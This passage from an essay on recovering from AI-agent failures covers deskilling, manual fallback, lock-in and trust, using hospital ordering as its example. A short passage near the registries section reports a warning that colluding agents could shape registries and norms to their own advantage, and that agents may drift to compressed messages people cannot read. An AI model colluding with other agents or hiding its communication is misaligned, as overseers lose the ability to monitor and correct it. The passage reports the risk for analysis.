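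In the hospital network as first described, the agents only place and accept orders, so a collapse of the scores breaks no machines, but it can still destroy goods. Technetium-99m, a radioactive material used in heart and bone scans, loses half its strength every six hours, so a dose that waits a day for an accepted order has about 6% left. Producers can make more once trade resumes. Insulin ruined by freezing is harder to replace if many suppliers lose it at once. If 100 of the 200 suppliers had given agents of one model family control of their cold stores, and all those agents made the same mistake on the same night, hospitals could not simply buy from another supplier nearby.

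## Can people run the service by hand and restart it?

A service can stay down even when every machine is intact, because nobody remembers how to do the work without the software. If the hospitals in the example network switch off their ordering agents, people have to order the insulin by telephone, which they may not have done for years.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why such a takeover is harder than it looks. The paper considers industrial plants where a computer did the work and a human operator stepped in when something went wrong. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. Something is also usually wrong with the plant when the operator takes over, so the job requires more skill than usual. Operators who run a plant by hand know its current state, and some arrived up to half an hour before a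 shift to learn it, but someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that knowledge.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. The automated plants of the early 1980s still had operators who had learned the work by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

An organisation that hands work to agents can lose everyday skill, such as the ability to place an order quickly and correctly. It can also lose the knowledge of how to restart a stopped service, which people rarely use and only one or two of them may have. Most grid engineers, for example, never perform a real black start, the procedure for restarting a power grid after a total shutdown. Finally, the organisation can lose the means of working by hand, such as paper forms, manual valves and spare staff, usually because a manager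 decides that they cost too much. It can buy new forms quickly and rebuild everyday skill through practice, but engineers may have to rediscover how to restart a service if nobody wrote it down.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known measurement of everyday skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the doctor's screen, and the date determined whether it was on or off. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648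 patients after.

The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study was not a randomised trial. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of these procedures as before. The second group of patients may therefore have differed in other ways, and the doctors may have been busier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the number of advanced adenomas per patient, which did not fall.

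Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a modest loss of skill.

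Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have become less attentive on the days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Their study design is closer to an agent failure, in which people lose the software and have to carry on without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling among doctors.

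### People who learn with AI

Studies of programmers mostly measure how well people learn something new, so they are better evidence about future staff than about present experts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which people with access to AI learned an unfamiliar programming library less well than people without it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 55 students. The AI group averaged 0.89 on the coding task against 0.69 for the others, but 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. The memory gap between the groups was the same 48 hours later.

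Not all studies found that using AI harms people's unaided performance. In the randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an AI assistant did no worse on a follow-up exercise without it, and those with less education did slightly better. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a trial in secondary-school mathematics where unrestricted AI lowered pupils' later unaided scores, but a tutor that guided them largely avoided this harm. According to the same paper, the randomised studies do not establish lasting skill loss. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found significant gains in learning to program only when students could still use AI during the test.

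An organisation can lose a skill even if no individual ever forgets anything, because people leave. Suppose 8% of the staff who can order by hand leave each year, and their replacements learn the job with agents and never acquire the skill. After ten years the remaining share is

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

so a purchasing team that started with 12 such people has about 5. If the hospital trains half of the replacements to order by hand, the net loss is 4% a year and about 66% remain. The programming studies suggest that giving newcomers the same AI tools as everyone else will not train them by itself.

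*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT firm with almost 1,000 employees, where accountants had to relearn a task after the firm gave up the software that did it. For over a decade, a specialised program had tracked the firm's equipment and calculated how much value it lost each year. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system, and the accountants had to do the calculations in spreadsheets. They found the work cumbersome and thought mistakes were likely. The evidence is thin, since only two of the first 13 people interviewed did this work themselves, but it concerns people who had to take a task back in practice.

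While the software works, people may not notice that they are losing their skills. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) describes an accounting firm where reliance on automation made people complacent, so they paid less attention to what the software was doing, checked its results less and let their competence lapse.

### Going back to manual work

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and switched off about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also erased computers and damaged the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations. Crews drove out and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The control centres were not fully working two months later, so staff kept operating parts of the grid manually. They could do this because the switches still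 had manual controls and the companies still had crews who used them. A more automated grid with fewer crews might have taken longer to restore, even if the attack had done less damage.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, was hit by ransomware in March 2019 and had to disconnect its plants from the company network. The smelters kept running at normal output with more manual work. The division that makes shaped parts for customers fell to about half of its normal output in the first days and was back to 70–80% after a week, but its building products business was still almost at a standstill. This is probably because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while a plant that makes parts to order has to know what each customer wants. In some plants, retired workers came back to show their colleagues the old methods, but a company cannot count on having such workers ten or twenty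 years after it automates.

Hospitals have the most experience of working on paper. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, staff across Ireland's public health service returned to paper records, and restoring all the systems took about four months. In October 2020, an attack on the University of Vermont Medical Center shut down its electronic records for nearly a month. The New York Times reported that staff tried to reconstruct complicated chemotherapy plans from memory, and that the cancer centre could treat only about a quarter of its usual chemotherapy patients. The nurses still knew how to give the drugs, but they no longer had the information the treatment depended on.

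A manual fallback can prevent a total loss of service without preventing all permanent harm. Hospitals can stay open during a ransomware attack by working on paper, but Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota, who studied the records of older Americans, estimated that a hospital's patient numbers fall by roughly a fifth in the first week. Among patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died, compared with the usual 3.

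### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, an American nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank, but it had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

Engineers built a new plant to make Fogbank, a warhead material, and followed the surviving records, but the material did not come out right. They eventually discovered that one ingredient was now too pure, because the process needed an impurity that the original ingredient had contained. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known this, so better records would not have included it. Government auditors reported that the problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year.

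The loss of Fogbank was reversible, but relearning the process took years. The government could wait because the old warheads still existed. Agents may leave a similar gap if they have learned useful habits that nobody has recorded. For example, an ordering agent might order from one supplier a day early because its deliveries always arrive late. Staff who take over with a complete list of suppliers and prices would still run short of that supplier's products.

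### Models in which the skill does not come back

In 2026 several researchers built mathematical models in which skill can stay low after people stop using AI. This is hysteresis in human ability. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, uses z for an organisation's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. The letter s stands for how much diagnosing, testing and searching people do themselves, also from 0 to 1. Ability changes at the rate

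dz/dt = η s z^γ (1 − z) − ρ (1 − s) z

The first part is learning through practice, at a speed set by η, and the second is decay through lack of practice, at a speed set by ρ. AI that simply supplies answers lowers s, while AI that makes people consider more possibilities can raise it.

Recovery depends on γ, which measures how much people's existing ability helps them rebuild. Battu assumes that γ is greater than 1, so a team that has lost its mentors and routines learns much more slowly than one that still has them. With the paper's example values (η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2), ability collapses towards zero if s, the share of the work people do themselves, stays below 0.5. If the AI then disappears and s returns to 0.85, ability recovers if more than about 5% of the maximum is left, and otherwise keeps falling. If s returns only to 0.6, the threshold is about 21%. If people do all the work themselves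 (s = 1), any remaining ability grows back.

The threshold also vanishes if γ is 1. With the other values unchanged, ability then recovers from any level above zero, so the trap depends on an assumption about how people relearn. Battu chose the numbers as illustrations and did not fit them to data. Battu proposes testing the idea by giving several groups the same final level of AI help after different histories of use, then comparing how they handle an unfamiliar problem.

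Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, did fit a model to data. They write H for human skill and D for the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α (H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − β H D

In the model, people learn at a rate α on the tasks they keep and forget at a rate β on those they delegate. A small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them start learning again even with no skill left. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than people and when others delegate. In the simulations, skill stayed above 0.80 if the AI's capability was below 0.80, but fell to about 0.16 at a capability of 0.90. Making people do a fifth of the tasks without AI raised this skill level to only about 0.31.

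Park and colleagues' own equation gives reason to doubt their claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. In the equation, skill always grows once people stop delegating (D = 0). At the learning rate that Park and colleagues fitted to school mathematics scores, 0.013 a year, it would take about 400 years to get from nothing to the average score of 2003, but real pupils do it by the age of 15. The fitted rate describes how slowly national averages change, so it is a poor guide to how fast people can relearn a job.

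The rates of forgetting are uncertain as well. Park and colleagues fitted most of them to one measured decline each, and a model with an adjustable rate can always match a single decline. One of these declines is the Polish colonoscopy result, which they treat as the loss after doctors stop using AI, although those doctors were still using it on other days. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of a threshold.

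In a model of financial markets, Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, assume that the error in a fund manager's own judgement grows with reliance on AI. If σ² is the size of that error, d the reliance and κ the speed of skill loss, then in each period

next σ² = σ² (1 + κ d)

When κ is zero, managers return to their own judgement as soon as the pressure to copy one another eases. When κ is positive, their own judgement has become a worse alternative, so the pressure has to fall below the level at which they first switched to AI. Meng and Chen estimate three quantities from market data to measure the resulting risk, but κ is not one of them, so the data do not show how large this effect is.

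### A timed drill without the agents

Operators can run a drill in which they switch off the agents and time how long staff take to restore a tolerable service. The drill also gives staff practice. Bainbridge recommended letting plant operators take control by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. The drill should use whoever is on duty, since the veterans may have left by the time of a real failure. Staff should also work without the agents' screens, because people normally lose their repair tools in a failure, as the engineers at Facebook and Rogers did.

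In the hospital network, the measure that matters is how many deliveries arrive, since a completed phone call does not treat anybody. Suppose that goods take L days to arrive and that deliveries then rise steadily from nothing to the normal level over T days, as staff find the right numbers and product codes. A hospital uses up L days of stock while it waits and half of T while deliveries rise, so seven days of stock are enough only if

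L + T/2 ≤ 7

If goods arrive two days after an order, staff have ten days to reach the normal level. A hospital whose staff need three weeks would use 12.5 days of stock, so the failure would reach patients before staff could reverse it. The hospital could avoid this by using less or holding more stock, but training staff may be cheaper.

The suppliers have to take part in the drill because they also need people who can work without agents. Suppose each of the 40 hospitals places 60 orders a day by telephone and each call takes ten minutes. Each hospital then has ten hours of calls a day, which two people can manage. Spread evenly, the 2,400 calls would take each of the 200 suppliers only two hours a day. But if ten large suppliers receive half of the orders, each has to answer 120 calls a day, which take 20 hours and require at least three people. A drill that involved only the hospitals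 would not reveal this.

The drill should continue until the agents are running again. Staff have to enter the telephone orders into the system before the agents restart, or the agents will have no record of them and will order the same goods twice. Someone also has to decide which agents to restart first and check their early orders. At a hospital that loses 8% of its trained staff each year, about a third of the people who took part in a drill will have left within five years, so the hospital needs to repeat the drill.

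## Can users return to the arrangement they had before?

Hospital staff who still know how to order by telephone can't do so if the suppliers have closed their order desks. Many arrangements are valuable mainly because other people use them, which economists call a network effect. A related effect, increasing returns, occurs when each new user makes a product better or cheaper for the next one, for example because its makers learn from experience. Both can cause lock-in, where a user who switches alone ends up worse off than one who stays, even if everyone would gain by switching together.

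### How a small lead settles the outcome

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which two technologies compete and each improves as more people adopt it. Users arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at the time, and keep it. Half naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other.

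Suppose the technologies are two tool registries, A and B, and the users are agent owners. R owners prefer A, S owners prefer B, and each existing user of a registry adds 2 to its value.

| | Value of registry A | Value of registry B |
|---|---|---|
| R owner | 15 + 2 × users of A | 6 + 2 × users of B |
| S owner | 6 + 2 × users of A | 15 + 2 × users of B |

At first all owners follow their own preference, so A's lead rises by one when an R owner arrives and falls by one when an S owner arrives, like the score in a coin-tossing game. Once A leads by 5, its lead is worth 10 to an S owner, which outweighs that owner's preference of 9 for B. Every later owner then chooses A, so its lead can only grow. If B gets 5 ahead first, it wins in the same way. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes a 5-owner lead for either side as an absorbing barrier, "a point of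 no return".

If the two sides start level, the contest lasts 25 arrivals on average. If A leads by x owners before either side has reached a lead of 5, its chance of winning is (x + 5)/10, so a lead of two owners gives it a 70% chance.

The winning technology may not be the better one, and a small incentive will not dislodge it. A subsidy of just over 1 is enough to make an S owner choose B when A leads by 5, but it has to exceed 91 when A leads by 50. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, warned that small subsidies would not revive the losing technology, while large ones could swing the whole market and drive out the winner.

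The two technologies can coexist if their benefits level off. If a registry stopped improving after its fourth user, a lead could never be worth more than 8, and S owners would keep choosing B.

### Why users who would all gain may stay put

Users in Arthur's model never switch, so it shows why newcomers keep joining the leader but not whether existing users could leave. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied that question in 1985. Suppose an old standard is worth 5 + 10x to each of its users, where x is the share of all users who use it, and a better one is worth 8 + 10(1 − x).

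| Share that has moved | Value of the old standard | Value of the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 8 |
| 20% | 13 | 10 |
| 35% | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 13 |
| 70% | 8 | 15 |
| 100% | 5 | 18 |

Each user would gain 3 over their original 15 if everyone moved, but the first to move alone would lose 7. Users do better by staying until 35% have moved, after which the rest have a reason to follow. Those who move early get less than their original 15 until 70% have moved.

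Farrell and Saloner showed that users with the same preferences would still all move if they decided in turn and each knew what the others wanted. The last user would follow the rest because moving would yield 18 and staying would yield 5. The second-last user would expect this and move too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier user. This reasoning fails if users doubt that others will follow, and similar doubt can keep two vendors from pausing their agents together. If the first user thinks that either everyone will follow or nobody will, moving is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone follows is above 0.7.

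If all users want the change, talking to each other overcomes the inertia. If some oppose it, talking can make the inertia worse, because an eager user who would have moved first and led the others to follow instead learns of the opposition and stays.

The same numbers apply to a return to the old standard. Suppose everyone has adopted the new standard and its own value then falls from 8 to 0. Users now get 10 each and would get 15 if they all returned, but a user who returns alone gets 5. A user gains by returning only after 25% of users have gone back. If nobody has maintained the old standard and its own value has also fallen to 0, a full return would give everyone 10, the same as now, so users have no reason to return.

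### The keyboard dispute

Economists disagree about how often lock-in does serious harm, and the standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes designed it in the 1870s to stop the typebars of early typewriters from jamming. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout survived because of its early lead, although better ones existed. AcaWiki's page on the paper lists three causes that David gave: typists' skills had to match the machines, training became cheaper as one layout spread, and typists could not easily unlearn what they knew.

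Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the Dvorak layout had never been shown to be much better. August Dvorak, who held the patent, had supervised a wartime US Navy study that favoured it, and a government study in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining typists. By 1990 the story of Dvorak's superiority had spread widely, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) found it in The New York Times and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants suited their users well.

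Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about the keyboard. Anyone can now change the layout in a computer's settings without affecting other people, yet few do, which suggests that the gain from switching is small.

They claim more broadly that harmful lock-in is rare, because the owner of a better standard can profit by paying people to adopt it. In the example above, the loss from switching early falls from 7 for the first user to 0 once 35% of users have switched. If the move is quick, covering these losses costs about 1.2 per user, averaged over all users, which is well below the gain of 3. David answered that measuring the harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so the harm is difficult to prove or rule out.

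The argument about owners matters for agents because an old arrangement may have no owner. A company that sells a rival registry might pay hospitals to switch to it. Nobody earns anything by persuading them to return to a free public catalogue, so returning probably depends on a government or an industry body.

### A slow change and a fast one

IPv4, the internet's original addressing system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published a larger replacement, IPv6, in 1995, and the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. Yet in 2025 slightly under half of Google's users reached it over IPv6.

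IPv4 and IPv6 cannot communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep running IPv4, or use a translation service, to reach everyone else. It gets most of the benefit only when nearly all other networks have moved and it can drop IPv4. Many devices can share one IPv4 address, so networks can delay the switch without much difficulty. The slow pace does make the change easy to reverse, since a network that has trouble with IPv6 can usually fall back on IPv4.

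A country cannot gradually change which side of the road it drives on, because a driver who switches alone will crash. Sweden drove on the left until five in the morning on 3 September 1967, when all traffic moved to the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters had rejected the change, but parliament approved it in 1963. Norway and Finland already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. The authorities spent four years preparing, kept most private traffic off the roads that night, and changed about 360,000 signs.

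Sweden could have gone back to driving on the left, but only with a second campaign of similar size, because it had converted its signs, junctions and buses. A fast change like this removes the old option. The move to IPv6 has been slow, so IPv4 has remained available for decades.

Private companies can also coordinate a fast change without a government order. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from using a particular track gauge (the distance between the rails) when more of the lines it connects to use it too. In 1886 the railways of the southern United States, which used a wider gauge than their northern neighbours, agreed on a date and moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. They had settled the plan months earlier, so the speed of the switch is a poor guide to how fast unprepared owners could act.

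### Conventions among AI agents

Groups of language models can create conventions that nobody chose. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group of 24 and had each pick one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five rounds, whereas the agents in De Marzo's groups saw everyone's opinion. The instructions did not mention a larger group.

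With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, and groups kept their convention once they had one.

The groups also favoured some letters because of a bias that a test of a single agent would miss. When the only choices were Q and M, a new Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, no different from chance, yet groups tended to settle on M. The bias appeared after a few rounds. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

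Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter, and measured how many it took to overturn the convention. The share needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Overturning M took more committed agents than overturning Q, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q even with no committed agents. A group that switches from a weaker convention to a stronger one may therefore need many more committed agents to switch back than it needed to leave.

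Critics objected that the models had probably read about this well-known game in training and were repeating its published results. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage" (2025)*, Ashery and colleagues pointed to the uneven choice of letters and the tipping points as evidence of more than trivial repetition. In a live network, the source of the behaviour matters less than whether it recurs, since deployed agents have read much the same text. The objection is stronger for situations nobody has written about, where an experiment with letters may predict little.

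The share of agents that must hold a norm at the start for it to spread also depends on how many agents meet at once. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that followed fixed rules and met in groups of different sizes. When agents met in pairs, a norm that 5% of them held at the start spread to about 91%. When they met in threes and followed the majority, a norm that started at 5% barely spread, while one that started at 15% reached 97%. When the norm started at 10%, the runs clustered near 1% or 96%, so chance decided the outcome.

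Lu and colleagues estimate that a norm on Moltbook, the social platform for agents, would need support from more than 30% of agents to take hold. About 93.5% of posts there get no reply, so few agents influence one another. The researchers calculated the threshold with a formula and did not test it by trying to change a norm on the platform. In separate tests of 22 real language models under identical conditions, adoption ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model.

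### Registries and protocols that newcomers must accept

Conventions become harder to reverse when they are stored in software that newcomers have to follow. Reid and colleagues describe how the agents in the AI Village were asked to deal with agents elsewhere and built a public page with files that other agents can read to find and contact them. The Village agents revised the page's rules when outside agents had trouble with them, and signed up to registries that other agents use. Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is assembling a registry that will score agents on accuracy, timeliness and past incidents.

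Reid and colleagues warn that a group of colluding agents could shape an ecosystem's registries, scores and informal rules to its own advantage. New agents would then treat the result as normal, which would keep it in place after the original group had gone. The researchers add that nobody has yet observed this at scale.

Replacing agents makes it harder to return to an earlier convention. If owners replace 10% of a network's agents each month and the new ones learn only the current convention, about 28% of the agents that used the earlier one remain after a year and 8% after two. The committed minority needed to restore the earlier convention would then have to come from outside the network. Agents may also drift towards compressed messages that people can't read, and if one agent went back to plain language on its own, its partners might no longer understand it.

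Shared protocols, which are rules for how programs exchange messages, have spread quickly. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to use outside tools, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation that December. Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, in April 2025, and IBM merged its rival protocol into it later that year.

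Payment protocols are less settled. OpenAI and Stripe published one for purchases by agents in 2025, Google published another, and Mastercard and Visa have their own systems. The tool protocol has probably passed Arthur's barrier, but the payment protocols have not, so an owner who dislikes one payment system can still choose another.

Dependence on a shared protocol is not in itself a failure. Its rules are public, so programmers can repair it, keep supporting older versions, or write an adapter that translates between it and a rival. In the example of the two standards, if an adapter gave each user 80% of the network benefit from people on the other standard, the new standard would be worth 8 + 8 = 16 to the first user to switch. Staying is worth 15, so users could move one at a time. A reputation service is harder to leave, because its value lies in records that a rival may not have.

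### Testing whether a return is possible

To judge whether users can return to their earlier arrangement, one first needs to know what share of them would have to go back together. Operators can estimate this by asking each user how many others would have to return before it was worthwhile for them to do the same. The share should be weighted by how much each user trades, since a few large suppliers can matter more than a hundred small ones.

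A regulator, a dominant customer or an industry body might convene those users and set a date for the move, and each user could promise to move only if enough others promise too. Sometimes one good free service can get users to move without this coordination. Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that let browsers check a website's identity and became almost universal. They know of no equivalent for the identities of agents.

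Users can return to the old arrangement only if it still exists. The simplest check is to use it, for example by placing a real order through the old channel and seeing whether the goods arrive.

Suppose the 40 hospitals bought through a shared online catalogue before they had agents. A supplier will staff its catalogue desk again if ten hospitals promise to order there, and a hospital will return once it can get half of its goods through the catalogue. If the ten largest suppliers provide half of every hospital's goods, they and ten hospitals can start the return, with only 20 of the 240 owners. The other 30 hospitals then have a reason to join, and the remaining suppliers follow their customers.

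The purchasing body that ran the catalogue could call the 20 together in a day. If half the usual goods started arriving at once, each hospital's seven days of stock would last 14, giving the other suppliers time to follow. But if the purchasing body deleted the catalogue when the agents took over and needs three weeks to rebuild it, the hospitals will run out of stock first, even if every owner wants to go back.

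## Does trust come back?

Even if all the hospitals in the example network could go back to their agents at the same time, some might refuse because they no longer trust the agents. Distrust is reasonable while a fault lasts, but it can continue after the fault is fixed because people who stop using a service don't find out that it has improved.

### The evidence trap

Suppose a hospital requires 99% reliability from a supplier's agent and has recorded 199 successful orders and 10 failures, a success rate of about 95%. If n more orders all succeed, the record meets the requirement when

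(199 + n) / (209 + n) ≥ 0.99

which gives n = 791. Each failure takes 99 successes to offset, so 10 failures take 990, and the hospital has seen only 199. At ten orders a day, the remaining 791 would take 79 days. If the repaired agent works 99.5% of the time instead of always, new failures set the record back and the hospital needs about 1,580 orders on average. But a hospital that has stopped ordering sees no successes, so its record stays at 95% however good the supplier has become.

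Someone who wrongly believes that an option is bad avoids it and never gets the information that would correct the belief, as Rich and Gureckis (2015) explain in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on one again, even a cold one. People who overrate a service tend to correct their mistake, because they keep using it and notice its faults. Suppose 100 hospitals use a service that works 99% of the time, which meets their standard, and each leaves for good after its first failure. After 100 orders each, about 63 will have left.

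The partners who stopped making offers in Vazquez's model were in a similar trap, and so were the agents that kept avoiding a recovered server in the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues.

If all ten failures came from a single fault that the supplier has since fixed, the hospital could count them as one. The record would then be 199 successes in 200, or 99.5%, and the hospital could start ordering again at once. Someone independent should confirm the common cause, because an unreliable supplier has an incentive to claim one. The hospital could also discard the old record and ask for test orders. If 299 in a row succeed, it can be 95% confident that the agent is at least 99% reliable, because a less reliable agent would manage such a run less than 5% of the time.

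Other users can also supply the missing evidence. If 39 of 40 hospitals are still ordering and share their results, the one that left might have 791 new results to look at within days. If all 40 left at the same time, none of them would have new results to share.

### Auction-rate securities

Financial markets have some of the best records of what happens after users leave. Auction-rate securities were bonds, typically with terms of 20 years or more, issued mostly by American cities, student loan authorities and investment funds. The market reached about $330 billion in 2007, according to the Chicago Fed's *Explaining the Decline in the Auction Rate Securities Market* (2008). Every few weeks, an auction reset the interest rate and gave holders a chance to sell. If too few buyers bid, the auction failed, so the holders had to keep their bonds and the borrower paid a penalty rate.

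Only 44 auctions of auction-rate securities failed between 1984 and the end of 2007, according to a count cited in *Liquidity, Runs, and Security Design* (Han and Li, 2008). The record was misleading because the banks that ran the auctions often bought the leftover bonds themselves, without being contractually obliged to. They stopped in February 2008, as mortgage losses mounted, and on 13 February more than 80% of auctions failed. The chemical company Ashland had put $15 million into these securities six days before Goldman Sachs withdrew its support, CFO magazine reported. The Port Authority of New York's interest rate jumped from 4.3% to 20%.

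Han and Li found that panic among investors and panic among banks made each other worse. Investors rushed to sell, which left the banks with more bonds to absorb. No bank wanted to be the first to let its auctions fail, but once one did, the others had less reputation to lose by following.

Starting in August 2008, banks agreed in settlements with regulators to buy back $56 billion of auction-rate securities, but the market did not revive. By July 2010, American states and cities had issued no new auction-rate bonds since the collapse, and $66.8 billion of their old ones were still outstanding, according to SIFMA's *US Municipal ARS Update* (2010). By March 2014 the total was $27 billion (Bond Case Briefs' *Former Citi Auction Rate Banker Heeds Lessons of Market Collapse*, 2016). The buybacks made up for past losses but gave nobody a reason to expect the next auction to succeed.

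The Chicago Fed article goes too far in concluding that the product was impossible because a loan can't be long-term for the borrower and short-term for the lender. Banks do much the same when they fund mortgages with deposits that customers can withdraw any day, but they are backed by deposit insurance and a central bank, and the auctions had no such backing. The investors who stayed away had learned that the old success rate depended on help that the banks could withdraw overnight, so they were not caught in the evidence trap.

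### Mortgage securities

Trust was harder to restore in private-label mortgage securities, which pay investors from a pool of home loans without a guarantee from a government-backed body such as Fannie Mae. Sales of new ones fell from $1.2 trillion in 2005 to $42.2 billion in 2013, according to Goodman's *The Rebirth of Securitization*. Buyers did not return even though issuers had fixed most of the product's faults, for instance by checking borrowers' incomes properly and giving investors standard data on every loan. In 2015 sales were still 72% below their 2001 level, while sales of securities built on car loans were 16% above theirs.

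Goodman traces part of the difference to how investors fared after the crisis. Banks that settled with the government over their treatment of borrowers could meet some of their obligations by cutting the debt on loans that investors owned. Several cities also proposed seizing loans from the pools and writing them down. None did, but Goodman argues that the proposals did more than anything else to convince investors that the securities did not protect them. Nobody was responsible for looking after the investors' interests, and the trustee who was supposed to enforce the lenders' promises normally had no access to the loan files. So investors still had reasons for distrust even after the loans improved.

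Investors also wanted a higher return on these securities, partly out of distrust and partly because the securities were hard to resell in such a small market. Lenders therefore did better by selling their best loans to banks. Wealthy borrowers hardly noticed the loss of the market, but it harmed people with less money and imperfect credit, who found loans scarce and expensive.

The market has since recovered a good deal. Sales rose 61% in 2025 (Ivey, *Non-Agency MBS Issuance Jumps 61% in 2025*, 2026), and in early 2026 they reached their highest level since 2007 (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Data/Rankings*, 2026). Sales of all US home mortgage securities came to $1.43 trillion in 2025 (Bancroft, *Residential MBS Issuance Up Nearly 15% in 2025*, 2026), of which $1.235 trillion had government backing (Bancroft, *Agency MBS Issuance Hits Three-Year High in 2025*, 2026). The remaining $195 billion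 or so was private. That is a sixth of the figure for 2005, the height of a boom in bad loans. Going by Goodman's numbers, sales in 2001 were roughly $210 billion, so, ignoring inflation, the market has taken about 18 years to get nearly back to where it was before the boom.

### Investors after a crash

People may stay away even when they can see evidence of a recovery without taking part. An investor who sold in a crash, for example, can still watch share prices recover. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) analysed surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007. After allowing for age, year and household circumstances, they found that people who had experienced low stock returns over their lives were less likely to own shares and more pessimistic about future returns.

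An earlier version of the study found that households whose lifetime returns were at the 90th percentile were about 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares than those at the 10th (Gorman, 2009, *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*). That is a large gap, since only 28.5% of households owned any. Recent years counted for more than distant ones, but early experiences faded very slowly. An operator that publishes a spotless record after a failure may therefore win over newcomers sooner than it wins back the people the failure harmed.

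Share trading itself can recover very fast. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in minutes and then rebounded, according to a preliminary report by the market regulators SEC and CFTC (2010). Individual shares were back to normal in about 20 minutes, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. Within weeks, the SEC and the exchanges worked out a rule that pauses trading in a share whose price moves too far.

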